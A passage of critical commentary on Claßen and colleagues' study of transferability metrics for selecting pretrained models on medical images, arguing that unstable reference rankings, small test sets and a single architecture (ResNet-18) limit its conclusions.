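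The ranking the metrics are supposed to match was also unstable. Claßen and colleagues fine-tuned every candidate twice, tuning the hyperparameters once for accuracy and once for AUROC. On the breast images, a model pretrained on colon tissue came second by accuracy and eleventh by AUROC. It tied with three other models for second place at 85.9%, and with only 156 test images, that accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 points. The 12 candidates ranged from 77.6% to 88.5%, so test-set noise alone could reorder much of the ranking.

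Agreement between the metrics and the reference rankings was low on all eight targets, whether the reference was accuracy or AUROC. Claßen and colleagues conclude that the metrics have a problem specific to medical images. Errors in the reference rankings could also be the cause, at least for the smaller test sets and for targets on which the candidates hardly differ. On the blood-cell images, for example, every candidate had an AUROC between 0.997 and 0.999. The study also used only one architecture, ResNet-18, so we cannot tell from it whether the metrics would do better at choosing between architectures.
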